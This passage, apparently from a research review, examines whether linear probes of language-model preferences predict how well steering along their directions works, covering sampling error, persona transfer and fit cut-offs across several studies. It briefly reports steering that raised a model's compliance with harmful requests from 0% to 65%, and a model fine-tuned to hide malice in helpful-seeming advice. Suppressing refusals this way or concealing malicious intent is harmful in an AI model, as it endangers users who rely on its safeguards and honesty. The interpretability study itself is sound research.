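| 50% | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.96–0.97 |
| 75% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.94–0.96 |

The steering effect peaks at 31% of the depth in Llama and at 44% in the other two models. By 75% of the depth, the effect has dropped to a sixth of its peak or less, while the probing score has lost only about 0.02. The researchers set the side-effect budget separately for each layer, so small differences between rows mean little, but the budget alone is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

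Steering sentiment, by contrast, still worked well at 75% depth and beyond. This may be because the sentiment test measures the next word, which a late change to the last token can influence directly. Choosing between tasks seems more like the truthfulness test, since the model has to carry information from the task's tokens to its answer, which takes further layers.

These results are only partly reassuring about Qwen-3.5-122B. They help explain why steering failed at layers 33 to 43, but Qwen also showed no clear effect at layers 12 and 24, which are at 25% and 50% of its depth. The three smaller models still showed 22% to 94% of their peak effects at those depths. If Qwen's window is as wide as theirs, steering at layers 12 and 24 should have had some effect, although ten pairs may have been too few to detect it.

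In an informal experiment on OLMo-3-32B, an open-weight base model, steering worked best in the same part of the network. An independent researcher wrote 135 pairs of responses, one kinder or more considerate than the other, and trained a probe to tell them apart at layers 16, 24, 32, 40 and 48 of 64. Steering worked cleanly at layer 24, which is 38% of the way through the model, almost exactly as deep as Gemma's best layer. At layer 32 it worked at moderate strengths but became unstable or reversed at high ones, and at layers 40 and 48 it did almost nothing. Fit could not have identified the best layer for steering, because the probe separated held-out pairs perfectly at all five.

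The perfect score is limited evidence because it covers only a few dozen pairs. A language model drafted them, and contrasting responses of this kind are often easy to tell apart. The blind human ratings of the steered text were also unfinished, so the evidence for the steering results is weaker than Gemma's. Of several directions fitted to the same data, the trained probe steered better than the difference of means. This goes against Sadeghi and Becker, though the comparison didn't control for side effects.

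Clean steering on OLMo took a vector 0.5 to 1 times as long as the residual-stream vector, at least ten times the relative strength of 0.05 that Gilg and colleagues used at most of Qwen's layers. The two experiments added their vectors at different tokens, so these strengths aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that a strength calibrated on one model may be far too weak for another.

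A second pilot on Qwen should therefore cover layers 13 to 20, use closely matched pairs and try a wide range of steering strengths at each layer. If the existing preference vector worked there, the first pilot would have failed because of where the researchers steered. If it didn't, they could test the architectural explanation by repeating the runs while forcing every token through its usual experts. They could then test the geometric explanation by repeating the runs with g in place of the ridge weights.

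## Small probes with weaker fit compared with full-scale ones

The probes for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B needed utilities for thousands of tasks on large models. A researcher with less computing power might measure 1,000 tasks on a model with 8 billion parameters and get an r of 0.60 instead of 0.867. That probe may still be useful, depending on why it fits worse.

| Cause | Effect on r | Effect on the direction | How to check |
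|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy test utilities | lowers it | none | repeat the measurement |
| Noisy training utilities | lowers it | adds random error | repeat the measurement |
| Few training tasks | lowers it | adds random error | train on even fewer tasks and see how far r falls |
| Small model | may lower it even with many tasks and exact utilities | may be stable but carry less about preferences | see whether r stays low after ruling out the other causes |

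Noise in the test utilities is the least harmful cause of weaker fit, because it lowers the observed correlation without making the probe's direction worse. If the probe's true correlation with the utilities is 0.90 but the test utilities have a reliability of 0.44, the observed r is 0.90 × √0.44, or 0.60.

Noise in the training utilities makes the probe's weights less precise. In ordinary regression, the variance of the estimated weights is proportional to s²/n, where n is the number of training tasks and s² is the variance in utilities that the probe leaves unexplained. Ridge regression behaves similarly when the penalty is moderate. On Gemma, about 25% of the variance is unexplained, and measurement error accounts for roughly 6 of those 25 percentage points. If the error grew to equal the true variation in utilities, reliability would be 0.5 and the unexplained variance would rise from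 0.25 to 1.13 times the original total variance. The researcher would then need about 4.5 times as many tasks to estimate the weights as precisely.

The same formula can help decide how to divide a fixed number of comparisons among tasks. Using half as many tasks, with twice as many comparisons for each, would halve the error to 0.03 and reduce the unexplained part to 0.22. But n would also halve, so the variance of the weights would rise by about 76%. At Gemma's noise level, it is better to measure more tasks, with fewer comparisons for each.

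A low r for a small model may mean that the model represents its preferences poorly, but it can also come from inconsistent choices, which Mazeika and colleagues found more often in smaller models. A researcher should therefore check how consistent the model's choices are before concluding that it represents its preferences poorly.

### Sampling error of r

A small test set leaves r uncertain. The conversion to z used for Gemma's main result turns an r of 0.60 into 0.693. On 250 test tasks, the standard error of z is 1/√247, or 0.064, and the 95% interval for r runs from 0.51 to 0.67. For the full-scale probe's r of 0.867 on 1,000 tasks, the interval runs from 0.85 to 0.88. It is narrower partly because the test set is larger and partly because correlations near 1 vary less from sample to sample. On 250 tasks, the interval for 0.867 would be 0.83 to 0.89, still less than half as wide as the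 one for 0.60.

Small test sets make it hard to compare mediocre probes. If one probe scores 0.60 and another scores 0.70 on separate sets of 250 tasks, the gap is about equal to the margin of error. Testing both on the same tasks can detect smaller differences, since an easy set of tasks tends to raise both scores.

The interval is calculated for a fixed probe and doesn't account for chance variation in the training sample, the inflation of r from reporting the best of several layers, or any bias in how the researchers measured the utilities. A small test set widens the interval but doesn't lower r on average.

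### Fewer tasks than activation entries

With 4,000 training tasks and 5,376 entries per activation, Gemma's full-scale probe already has more weights than tasks. Ridge regression can still predict because of where its weights come from. The weight vector is always a weighted sum of the training activations, measured from their mean:

w = Σ aᵢ (xᵢ − x̄).

With 1,000 tasks, w therefore lies in a subspace of at most 999 of the 5,376 dimensions. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and almost any sample of tasks will include the directions with the most variation, so this restriction is less serious than it would be if activations varied equally in all directions. If the high-variation directions carry most of the information about utility, 1,000 tasks may be enough to predict it. The sample is much less informative about directions in which activations barely vary.

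*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the forum report of the Gemma study, used 10,000 training tasks, more than the 5,376 activation entries. The current paper used 4,000 and got almost the same r. Having fewer tasks than entries evidently didn't make r collapse, but other changes between the versions, including a new test set, could have hidden a small loss. A learning curve would settle this, with probes trained on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 of the same tasks and all scored on the same test set.

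### Measuring the stability of the direction

A flat learning curve would show that r is stable, but not that the probe's direction is. To measure the direction's stability, one can randomly split the training tasks into two halves, fit a probe on each, and compute the cosine c between the two weight vectors. The direction of a ridge probe depends on α/n, the penalty divided by the number of training tasks, so a probe trained on half as many tasks should get half the α.

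The result has a simple interpretation if we treat each weight vector as w* + e, where w* is the average over many possible samples and e is random error. In thousands of dimensions, the errors from two separate samples are nearly at right angles to each other and to w*. It follows that

c = ‖w*‖² / (‖w*‖² + ‖e‖²),

and that each half-probe has a cosine of √c with w*. Doubling the number of tasks halves ‖e‖². Two probes trained on separate sets of the full size would therefore have a cosine of

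c′ = 2c / (1 + c),

and the full probe would have a cosine of √c′ with w*.

| Cosine between the halves | Full probe's cosine with w* |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 |

If the later layers respond to w* and ignore the random error, steering with the full probe in the last row would be only 43% as effective as an equal push along w*. Multiplying the strength by 2.3 would restore the effect if the model stayed coherent. Even a cosine of 1 would show only that the procedure keeps producing the same direction, which might represent a descriptive feature such as task length.

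The refits by Gilg and colleagues, which left out one data source at a time, are the nearest published test on Gemma.

| Source left out | Tasks left | Correlation of utilities | Cosine with original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BailBench | 3,600 | 0.990 | 0.959 |
| STRESS-TEST | 3,398 | 0.974 | 0.801 |
| WildChat | 3,001 | 0.945 | 0.830 |
| MATH | 2,996 | 0.935 | 0.748 |
| Alpaca | 3,000 | 0.931 | 0.705 |

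Each refit shares most of its tasks with the original, so these cosines should be high. Under the simple model above, dropping a random quarter of the tasks would leave a cosine of at least √0.75, or 0.87, however noisy the weights are. The three refits with about 3,000 tasks are all below this, and the one without STRESS-TEST is below the corresponding minimum of 0.92, so losing tasks at random can't account for these changes. Removing a source also changes the mixture of tasks, and the researchers refitted the utilities from fewer comparisons and chose α again. Any of these could have rotated the direction further. Removing BailBench's harmful requests hardly changed the direction, so the probe doesn't depend on those particular examples.

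### When a low cosine matters

Two probes with a low cosine can still make nearly the same predictions, as in the earlier example of the weights (1, 0) and (1, 1). In general, the correlation between their predictions is

w₁ᵀCw₂ / √( w₁ᵀCw₁ · w₂ᵀCw₂ ),

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is a cosine in which each direction counts according to how much the activations vary along it. Small samples mostly leave the weights uncertain where the variation is small, so the halves can disagree about many weights and still rank tasks alike. For monitoring a model, the correlation between predictions is the number that matters. For steering, which adds the whole vector, the plain cosine is at least as important.

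A cosine can also be high in rescaled coordinates and low in the original ones, or the reverse. The forum report's author rescaled each activation entry to a variance of 1 before training. Converting the weights back means dividing each by its entry's original standard deviation, which enlarges the weights on entries that vary little. Steering takes place in the original coordinates, which Gilg and colleagues also use for their refits.

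The cosine between probes for different personas is also hard to interpret without a split-half cosine. Gilg and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's default assistant and on six prompted personas. The cosine between weight vectors averaged only 0.09 and was highest, at 0.31, between the strategist and the mathematician. They attribute the low values to the fact that many different weight vectors can read the same feature. Sampling error is another possible reason. It multiplies the underlying cosine by √(c₁c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the two personas' split-half cosines, each between two probes trained on separate samples for the same persona. If both were 0.3, an observed 0.09 would correspond to an underlying cosine of about 0.3, and the strategist and the mathematician could share the same direction. If both were 0.9, the observed cosines would be close to the underlying ones, and the directions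 would really be far apart.

### A small model: Llama-3.1-8B

Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on a small model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with utilities from a sample of only 1,000 tasks. They wanted to know whether it could track preference changes that came from training instead of a prompt. Other researchers had already fine-tuned versions of this model to be, for example, sarcastic, poetic or loving, and one version to hide malice in seemingly helpful advice.

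They measured each version's utilities, trained the probe on the original model, and applied it without retraining to the fine-tuned versions' activations. The baseline was the correlation between the old and new utilities, because a probe that only repeated the original preferences would do no better than that. With the best of five layers for each character, the probe beat this baseline for all eleven characters tested. The malicious version had the largest gain, with a baseline of −0.14 and a probe r of 0.25.

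Sampling error is unlikely to explain that result. With 1,000 tasks, the confidence interval around 0.25 runs from 0.19 to 0.31, and picking the highest-scoring of five equally good layers would add only about 0.04 by chance. Layer choice could account for a larger share of the other characters' gains, which were smaller.

The numbers for Gemma's evil persona are almost the same. Its utilities correlate with the assistant's at −0.146, and the assistant's full-scale probe predicts them at 0.243. Transfer was therefore about the same in a model less than a third of Gemma's size, with a much smaller task sample. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the characters differ and one comes from fine-tuning and the other from a prompt. But it is evidence that an 8-billion-parameter model can have a signal that follows its changed preferences.

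An r of 0.25 is still weak. If predictions and utilities both follow bell curves, the share of pairs that the probe puts in the right order is

½ + arcsin(r)/π,

which gives 58% for 0.25, 70% for 0.60 and 83% for 0.867. The Llama probe beats its baseline clearly enough to show that it does more than repeat the original preferences, but it would be a poor tool for predicting what the malicious model will choose.

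Small models might even be better for this kind of transfer. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to compress the preferences of different personas into a shared set of directions, while a larger one can keep them separate. They also fine-tuned a version of Qwen to have a sadist's preferences and found almost no transfer to it, which fits this idea. But there are too few models, and their fine-tuning differs too much, to establish a trend with size.

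### Several personas in the training data

For a probe trained on limited data, the choice of data may matter more than the amount. The forum report describes a test of this on Gemma with the default assistant and four personas: a practical Midwesterner, an aesthete, a villain and a sadist. Probes were trained on some of them and tested on another, always with 2,000 training tasks in total and 250 for evaluation. The mean r on the persona left out was 0.49 with one training persona, 0.67 with three, and 0.71 with all four remaining personas, at only 500 tasks each. Gilg and colleagues also report the rise from 0.49 to 0.71 in the current paper.

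A likely reason is that descriptive shortcuts stop working when the training data includes both personas. The assistant likes mathematics, so a probe trained on the assistant alone can lower its error by giving weight to a feature for maths problems. The aesthete finds mathematics repulsive, so in the combined data that feature goes with high utility for one persona and low utility for the other. To fit both, the probe has to use something that follows each persona's own preferences.

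However, four training personas are also more likely than one to include a persona similar to the one left out. In the forum report's results, a probe trained on the villain predicted the sadist's utilities at 0.68, while one trained on the assistant did very poorly. Adding the villain to the training data would therefore raise the score on the sadist even if the probe learnt nothing general. Comparing the mixed probe with the best single-persona probe for each target would separate the two explanations. If the mixed probe scored higher, its advantage would have to come from combining personas.

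### A better fit but worse transfer

The current version compares seven personas using full-scale probes, each trained on 4,000 tasks. The contrarian's probe predicted its own persona's utilities least accurately but transferred best to the other personas, at all five layers tested. The slacker's probe fit its own persona best but transferred worst at every layer. The average transfer r over all 42 combinations of training and target persona was about 0.44.

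The slacker's prompt describes a preference for whatever takes the least effort. A probe could predict this preference very well from a task's length and difficulty, but those features would be of little use for predicting the preferences of a persona that doesn't mind effort. The slacker's weight vector is also almost at right angles to all the others. More generally, the probes stayed biased towards the persona they were trained on. When Gilg and colleagues applied one persona's probe to another's activations, its predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the training persona's utilities, but only at 0.43 with those of the persona it was supposed to predict. These averages exclude the assistant.

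The contrarian's prompt describes a preference for the task nobody else would choose. Perhaps no simple feature of the text predicts this preference well, so the probe had to rely on a more general signal. But the contrarian's utilities may simply be noisier, which would lower the fit without systematically biasing the probe's direction. Repeating the utility measurement for each persona would show how much of the difference in fit is due to noise.

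The two extremes show that one can't choose between probes for a new context by their fit in the old one. A small probe with an r of 0.60 could transfer better than a full-scale one with an r of 0.87 if the full-scale probe fits better only because it has learnt a descriptive shortcut that the small one hasn't. With only seven probes, however, the extremes don't show that a worse fit improves transfer.

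### Probes trained on choices or labels

Some studies train a classifier on two kinds of example instead of fitting utilities to many tasks. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*. They used a large model, Llama-3.3-70B, but say such a probe needs only hundreds of training examples. Their simulated agents chose between 50 tokens (a currency) for certain and a 50% chance of n tokens. The researchers varied n, labelled each trial by whether the model took the risk, and trained a logistic regression on the activations at the end of the prompt. They used a similar procedure for offers to share money. The probe classified 82% of held-out preference trials correctly.

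Adding the probe's direction at layer 48 of 80 also steered the agents. Without steering, they switched to the risky option when n was around 125. With it, Fan and colleagues could move the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200, with an average error of about 2 tokens. They searched for the strength that produced each target, so the small error shows that the effect can be finely adjusted but doesn't show that a strength chosen in advance would work on a new task. The switching point was harder to adjust with prompts. Describing an agent as "barely risky" didn't change it, while "slightly risky" moved it to between 20 and 25.

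The held-out accuracy is weak evidence that the probe detects an attitude to risk. All the training choices came from the same model, and whether it took the gamble depended on n. A probe could therefore classify many trials correctly by detecting a large prize. Steering could work for the same reason, since a model that represents the prize as larger should be more willing to gamble. A stricter test would hold n fixed and check whether the probe separates cautious agents from bold ones.

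Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, also used a small dataset, with 400 questions for training and 100 for testing. They wrote each question with one short-term and one long-term answer, such as what a team can deliver in 30 days and what position it wants in 10 years, and recorded Qwen3-32B's activations on both answers. The labels describe the answers, not the model's preferences, so even a perfect score would show only that the model represents the difference between short-term and long-term answers.

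The researchers compared four ways of fitting the direction. The difference between the two average activations classified 96% of held-out answers correctly, and the other three methods reached 99%. On another 300 questions without explicit time words, the difference of averages scored 77% and the others scored 80% to 84%. The researchers still chose the difference of averages for steering because it is the usual way to compute steering vectors.

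The steering worked well. At layer 44 of 64, the model made long-term choices on the held-out questions 34% of the time with strong negative steering, 77% with none and 93% with strong positive steering, a gap of 59.4 percentage points between the two extremes. Steering along a random direction, with a vector of the same length at right angles to the first, never changed the share by more than 5.6 points. But at the greatest strength, the steering vectors were 36% to 63% as long as the average activation, depending on the layer, compared with at most 6% in the main experiment on Gemma.

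Mráz and Shenk then asked the model to choose between money now and more money later, a task not used in training. At layer 40, the unsteered model accepted a delay when the later sum was about 2.7 times the immediate one, averaged over delays from an hour to ten years. Steering one way raised this ratio to 8.3, and steering the other way lowered it to 1.1. These shifts are better evidence that the direction affects preferences about time than the classification accuracy is, although the researchers acknowledge that the direction may also carry related properties such as urgency and abstraction. They didn't steer with the three more accurate probes, so we can't tell whether the extra accuracy would have helped or hurt steering.

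Classification accuracy also isn't directly comparable to r. If the scores in two classes of equal size follow bell curves of the same width, 82% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68 between score and label, and 96% to about 0.87. The 0.87 matches Gemma's r, but the task is much easier. Mráz and Shenk made sure their answers were clearly short-term or long-term, so their probe never had to rank the intermediate cases that make up much of an ordinary task pool.

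### Does a larger probe steer better?

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) came closer to the utility method in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*. They had Gemma-2-9B choose between two gambles 3,000 times, each time keeping the gamble it picked and replacing the other with a random one. Gambles the model prefers stay in the comparison longer, so how often it chooses each kind measures its preference on a continuous scale. They regressed this measure on the activations and used the weights as a steering vector. This vector shifted choices in four test gambles towards or away from risk, while a vector computed from lists of words about risk and safety had little effect.

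They used lasso regression, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero. If two activation entries carry the same information, lasso may keep either one, depending on the sample. Two lasso probes trained on different samples could therefore have a cosine similarity near zero and still predict equally well, so a split-half test would be especially useful.

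These studies show that a probe can steer a model without being trained on thousands of tasks. Because they differ in model, target, layer and strength, they don't show how much steering improves with more data. Zhu and colleagues also repeated their main experiments on Gemma-2-2B, but changing the model changes more than the size of the probe. None of the studies discussed here tests steering while varying only the number of tasks used to train the probe.

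Gilg and colleagues' data would allow such a test on Gemma. One could train probes on several random subsets of 250, 1,000 and 4,000 tasks, add each probe's direction at layer 23, and compare the model's choices on the same closely matched pairs. If sampling error is the only problem with small probes, the shift in log-odds at a fixed, low steering strength should be proportional to each probe's cosine with the average direction. If a small probe steered much better than its cosine predicts, that would suggest the model also responds to the parts of the direction that vary between samples.

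## What a fit threshold can and cannot settle: a study with a 0.85 cut-off

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) tests whether language models write better when a good result would bring about an outcome they prefer. To measure each model's preferences, the researchers fitted Thurstonian utilities to its forced choices. Before running the main experiment, they required these utilities to predict at least 85% of held-out choices. This cut-off checks the utilities rather than a probe, and the researchers did not examine the models' activations, so meeting it is no evidence that any direction inside a model encodes the utilities.

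### The 0.85 check

They tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5-9B, on four kinds of outcome. Three involved saving the lives of people from different religions, people from different countries, or animals of different species. The fourth was political policies. This gave 28 combinations of model and outcome type, each with 136 to 168 outcomes. For each combination, the researchers held out 5% of all pairs of outcomes (459 to 701 pairs) and fitted the utilities to comparisons from the rest.

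All 28 fits passed the 0.85 cut-off, with accuracies from 0.889 to 1.000 and a mean of 0.944. The lowest accuracy comes from the policy domain, where 459 held-out pairs give a standard error of about 0.015, so it is more than two standard errors above the cut-off. Zhou and Ackerman call the cut-off a sanity check and give no reason for its value. Any cut-off up to 0.889 would have kept the same 28 fits.

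The test was also fairly lenient, because it held out pairs rather than whole outcomes and many of the pairs were probably easy. Within a single religion, species or country, the utilities rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved, so it is easy to predict the preference between saving 1,000 people and saving one. But the policies have no such numbers, and accuracy on them still averaged 0.921.

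The 0.85 cut-off doesn't carry over to other experiments. Zhou and Ackerman collected the choices at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. The forum report on Gemma puts the highest achievable accuracy on its noisier data at about 87%, so a perfect probe would barely have passed, and the actual probe, which reached 77%, would have failed. An accuracy of 0.85 also isn't equivalent to an r of 0.85. Under the bell-curve formula for pairwise accuracy, it corresponds to an r of 0.89. By the same formula, the Gemma probe's r of 0.867 corresponds to an accuracy of 83%, so it would pass a cut-off of 0.85 for r but fail the same cut-off for accuracy.

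### Preferred outcomes did not improve the writing

In the main experiment, each model did the same writing task twice. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's utilities in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models then compared the two texts without seeing the promise.

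Of 8,400 pairs of texts, 3,865 had a clear winner. The text written for the preferred outcome won in 51.2% of those pairs, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for that text.

The tasks left room for improvement, and the judges could detect improvements. When Zhou and Ackerman added an appeal for maximum effort, the resulting text won 76.8% of the time. When they called the model "world-class" rather than "skilled", the text won 61.2% of the time.

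The high accuracy found in the check makes it unlikely that inaccurate utilities explain this null result. If they had been inaccurate, the model might not have preferred many of the supposedly preferred outcomes, and a win rate near 50% would have been unsurprising. Other explanations remain possible. For example, the prompt included an instruction to focus solely on the topic, which may have encouraged the model to disregard the promise.

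However, when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the models' texts won only 40.5% of contests against texts written with no promise. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes separately and report no utilities for them. The models may have written worse because they valued these causes far less than anything in the bottom third, or because they were trained to resist harmful requests. The first explanation would mean that utilities do affect effort at the extremes.

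A modest effect within the tested range is also possible. Each additional unit of utility difference multiplied the odds of winning by an estimated 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. At the top of that interval, going from the smallest difference in the sample to the largest would raise the win rate from 50% to about 63%.

Still, even a probe that predicted these utilities perfectly would have been almost no help in predicting how well the models wrote. According to Zhou and Ackerman, earlier work by Slama and colleagues had more mixed results: preferences predicted models' refusals and donation advice, but did not consistently predict their performance on tasks. Whether a utility matters therefore depends on the behaviour, and no measure of fit to choices can show which behaviours it matters for.

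### Four outcomes of a steering experiment

A cut-off for a probe would have a similar role. Its value depends on what happens when researchers steer with the probe's direction.

| | Steering changes choices | Steering has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Good fit | Supports calling it a preference direction | Counts against this direction at this layer and strength, not against the fit |
| Poor fit | Something moved the choices, but its meaning is unclear | Shows almost nothing |

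Gemma-3-27B is the clearest case of a probe direction that both fits well and affects choices. Steering shows that the direction can change choices, and the fit shows that it normally varies with the model's preferences. Calling it a preference direction requires both, though other descriptions may still be possible, such as a refusal direction. Gilg and colleagues found further evidence by adding sentences such as "You adore cheese" to the prompt. The resulting changes in the probe's scores on tasks about the targeted subjects correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices.

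They also steered Gemma on ordinary requests instead of forced choices. Adding the vector at a strength of 0.05 raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it made the model refuse some harmless ones. A direction that only suppressed refusal could explain these effects, but not why the model sometimes turned down ordinary work as beneath it under positive steering. The direction therefore affects more than the choices used to find it, but these results don't show that the model would work harder for outcomes it prefers.

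When a well-fitting direction has no effect, the cause may have little to do with fit. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* breaks the effect of a small push along a direction into three factors. Capacity is how much the push changes the model's output. Responsiveness is how much room the target concept's probability has to change. Alignment is how well the change in output favours the target concept over other outputs. In tests on four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it.

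The effect of steering can be hard to see in pairs with a clear favourite, because the same small change in log-odds shifts a probability of 0.99 about 25 times less than a probability of 0.5.

The same problem is worse when the behaviour never occurs without steering. In an experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe perfectly distinguished true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Adding the probe's direction at up to 8.6% of the typical length of the residual-stream vector produced no consistent change in 1,000 trials per setting. But the unsteered model never answered truthfully in those trials, so the experiment could only have detected an increase, and small pushes have the least effect at that starting rate.

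The choice of layer can also produce a null result. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that a direction for output language worked best in the late layers of a small Qwen model, but in the early and middle layers of a small Llama model. The null result on Qwen-3.5-122B came from a few layers and ten pairs, so it may be due to the choice of layer.

Even directions at the same layer can differ widely in how well they steer a model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) covers conflicts between instructions, such as whether to answer in JSON or plain text. At layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, the direction that best separated the cases raised the steering score only from 0.132 to 0.156. The average of four probes, each trained on one kind of conflict, raised it to 0.530 at the same layer. A researcher who tried only the best-fitting direction might have concluded that the layer played no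 part in the behaviour.

A poorly fitting direction may steer well for reasons unrelated to preference, such as drawing the model's attention to one task. Damage to the output can also be mistaken for a steering effect. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports one setting where the raw steering score reached 0.276 while 98.3% of the responses were repetition loops.

If a probe fits held-out utilities poorly and steering along its direction has no effect, the result has too many possible causes to be informative. The utilities may be noisy, the training set too small, the layer wrong or the steering too weak, or the model may have no linear direction that represents its preferences.

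Researchers therefore don't need a threshold to establish that steering works. If a direction shifts choices far more than suitable control directions do, and the answers remain coherent, the effect is real whatever the probe's r. They do need a threshold to interpret a null result, because if a direction carries little information about preferences, its failure to steer isn't evidence about preferences. And if a direction does steer, they need a threshold to justify calling it a preference direction. *Representation Without Control* (2026) likewise treats reading and steering together as a stronger test than either alone.

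### Do vectors that fit better steer better?

The best evidence that fit predicts steering comes from Anthropic's study of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral text. They did not fit any of the vectors to preferences.

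The model then chose between pairs of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. These choices determined each activity's Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. The activation of the "blissful" vector on an activity's words correlated with its Elo score at r = 0.71, and that of the "hostile" vector at r = −0.74.

In the steering experiment, the researchers added one vector at a time to the words of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that was evenly matched with an unsteered one would then win 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. Across 35 vectors, each vector's correlation with preference predicted the Elo shift it produced at r = 0.85.

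This comparison holds much more constant than the one between Gemma and Qwen, because the model, layers, activities and strength are the same for every vector. But the 0.85 does not by itself show that vectors with a better fit steer more strongly. Suppose the vectors' correlations with preference were spread evenly from −0.7 to 0.7, and every positive vector raised Elo by 200 points while every negative one lowered it by 200. The correlation between a vector's r and its effect on Elo would then be √3/2, or about 0.87, even though a vector with an r of 0.1 steered as strongly as one with an r of 0.7. Testing whether better fit brings stronger steering would require calculating the correlation separately for the positive and the negative vectors.

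The 35 vectors are also probably not independent tests. Emotions vary widely in how pleasant they are, and many of the vectors may be stronger or weaker versions of one direction from unpleasant to pleasant. Both the correlation with preference and the steering effect would then be roughly proportional to a vector's position along that direction. A plot of one against the other would be close to a straight line even if steering was very weak or had the opposite effect from the one expected.

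Hong (2026, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*) found something similar after repeating the procedure on an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 171 emotions and 205,200 stories. The vectors predicted preferences about as well as on Claude, with correlations of 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile". But across the 35 vectors used for steering, the correlation between a vector's fit to preferences and the shift that steering with it produced was −0.962. Only 3 of the 35 moved preferences in the expected direction. Steering with "content" lowered the steered activities' scores by an average of 4.6 points, which would reduce an activity's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 49.3%.

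Hong interprets the strong correlation as confirmation of a robust causal structure. He attributes the reversed sign to the model's safety training, arguing that pleasant emotions made helpful activities more attractive but made unsafe ones so much less attractive that the average fell. However, his earlier run on the same model, with 30 emotions and far fewer stories, had a correlation of 0.868, and all ten signs he checked were correct. Safety training can't by itself explain why the sign changed between two runs on the same model. He also attributes the small shifts to Llama's narrower range of Elo scores. That range is 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but the shift for "content" is 46 times smaller than the one for "blissful". The reproduction therefore supports the finding that emotion vectors predict preferences, but gives little support to the finding that they steer them.

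Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe is not the best steering direction. This need not conflict with the Claude result, because the two comparisons vary different things. Sofroniew and colleagues built all their vectors in the same way for different concepts, so a higher correlation probably means that the concept is closer to preference. Sadeghi and Becker built probes for a single concept in different ways, and their probes gained fit by cancelling correlated noise. Steering may therefore get stronger when r rises because the concept is more relevant, but weaker when r rises because the probe filters noise better.

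### What a cut-off for r could rest on

None of the studies discussed here, including that of Gilg and colleagues, proposes a minimum r for steering. Hong counts the emotions whose correlation with preference exceeds 0.3 in absolute value, and finds 139 of 171. With 64 activities, an unrelated vector would reach 0.3 less than 2% of the time. This cut-off therefore separates real correlations from chance, but his results show that it doesn't identify the vectors that steer.

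A defensible cut-off could draw on four quantities already used in this literature. This suggestion is based on the cases above and is not an established standard.

Noise in the test utilities limits the r a probe can reach, so researchers should correct for it before comparing r with any cut-off. A probe with an r of 0.70 on utilities with a reliability of 0.60 has a corrected r of 0.90, while a probe with an r of 0.80 on utilities with a reliability of 0.95 has a corrected r of only 0.82. Applying a cut-off of 0.75 to the uncorrected values would reject the better probe and accept the worse one.

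The probe should also beat a strong text encoder on the same held-out tasks. The comparison should consider how much their predictions overlap as well as the difference in r. Suppose the probe has an r of 0.70 and the encoder 0.63, so that the encoder explains 40% of the variance. If their predictions correlate at 0.9, the two together explain 49%, which is 9 percentage points more than the encoder alone. If they correlate at 0.6, the two together explain 56%, which is 16 points more. The probe has more information that the encoder lacks in the second case, even though its lead in r is the same.

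When deciding whether to call a probe's direction a "preference direction", r on unseen topics should count for more than r on familiar ones, because r on familiar topics was nearly the same for Gemma's original probe and for a second probe trained after the first probe's direction was removed. The required correlation should hold within each unseen topic as well as in the pooled data.

Stability of the direction matters most for null results, because sampling error in the steering vector can weaken the effect. Under the simple model of sampling error used earlier, requiring a split-half cosine of at least 0.5 would keep the full probe's cosine with the average direction above 0.8. Sampling error would then remove at most a fifth of the expected effect, so it couldn't explain a complete absence of steering. But a stable direction may still be the wrong one to steer along, so this requirement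 can't replace tests at several layers and strengths.

Any cut-off value would still be a convention. In a separate experiment, Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and steering directions between models and measured how much of their performance remained. They decided before seeing the results that 80% or more would count as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak, and they call these round values rather than estimates. The criteria classified only 3 of 12 model pairs and left the other 9 inconclusive, although in 11 of the 12 the transferred steering direction kept less of its effect than the probe did. Researchers who set a cut-off for r should likewise report the underlying figures. Fixing the cut-off before steering would still help, because it would keep them from deciding that a probe was good enough only after seeing whether it steered.
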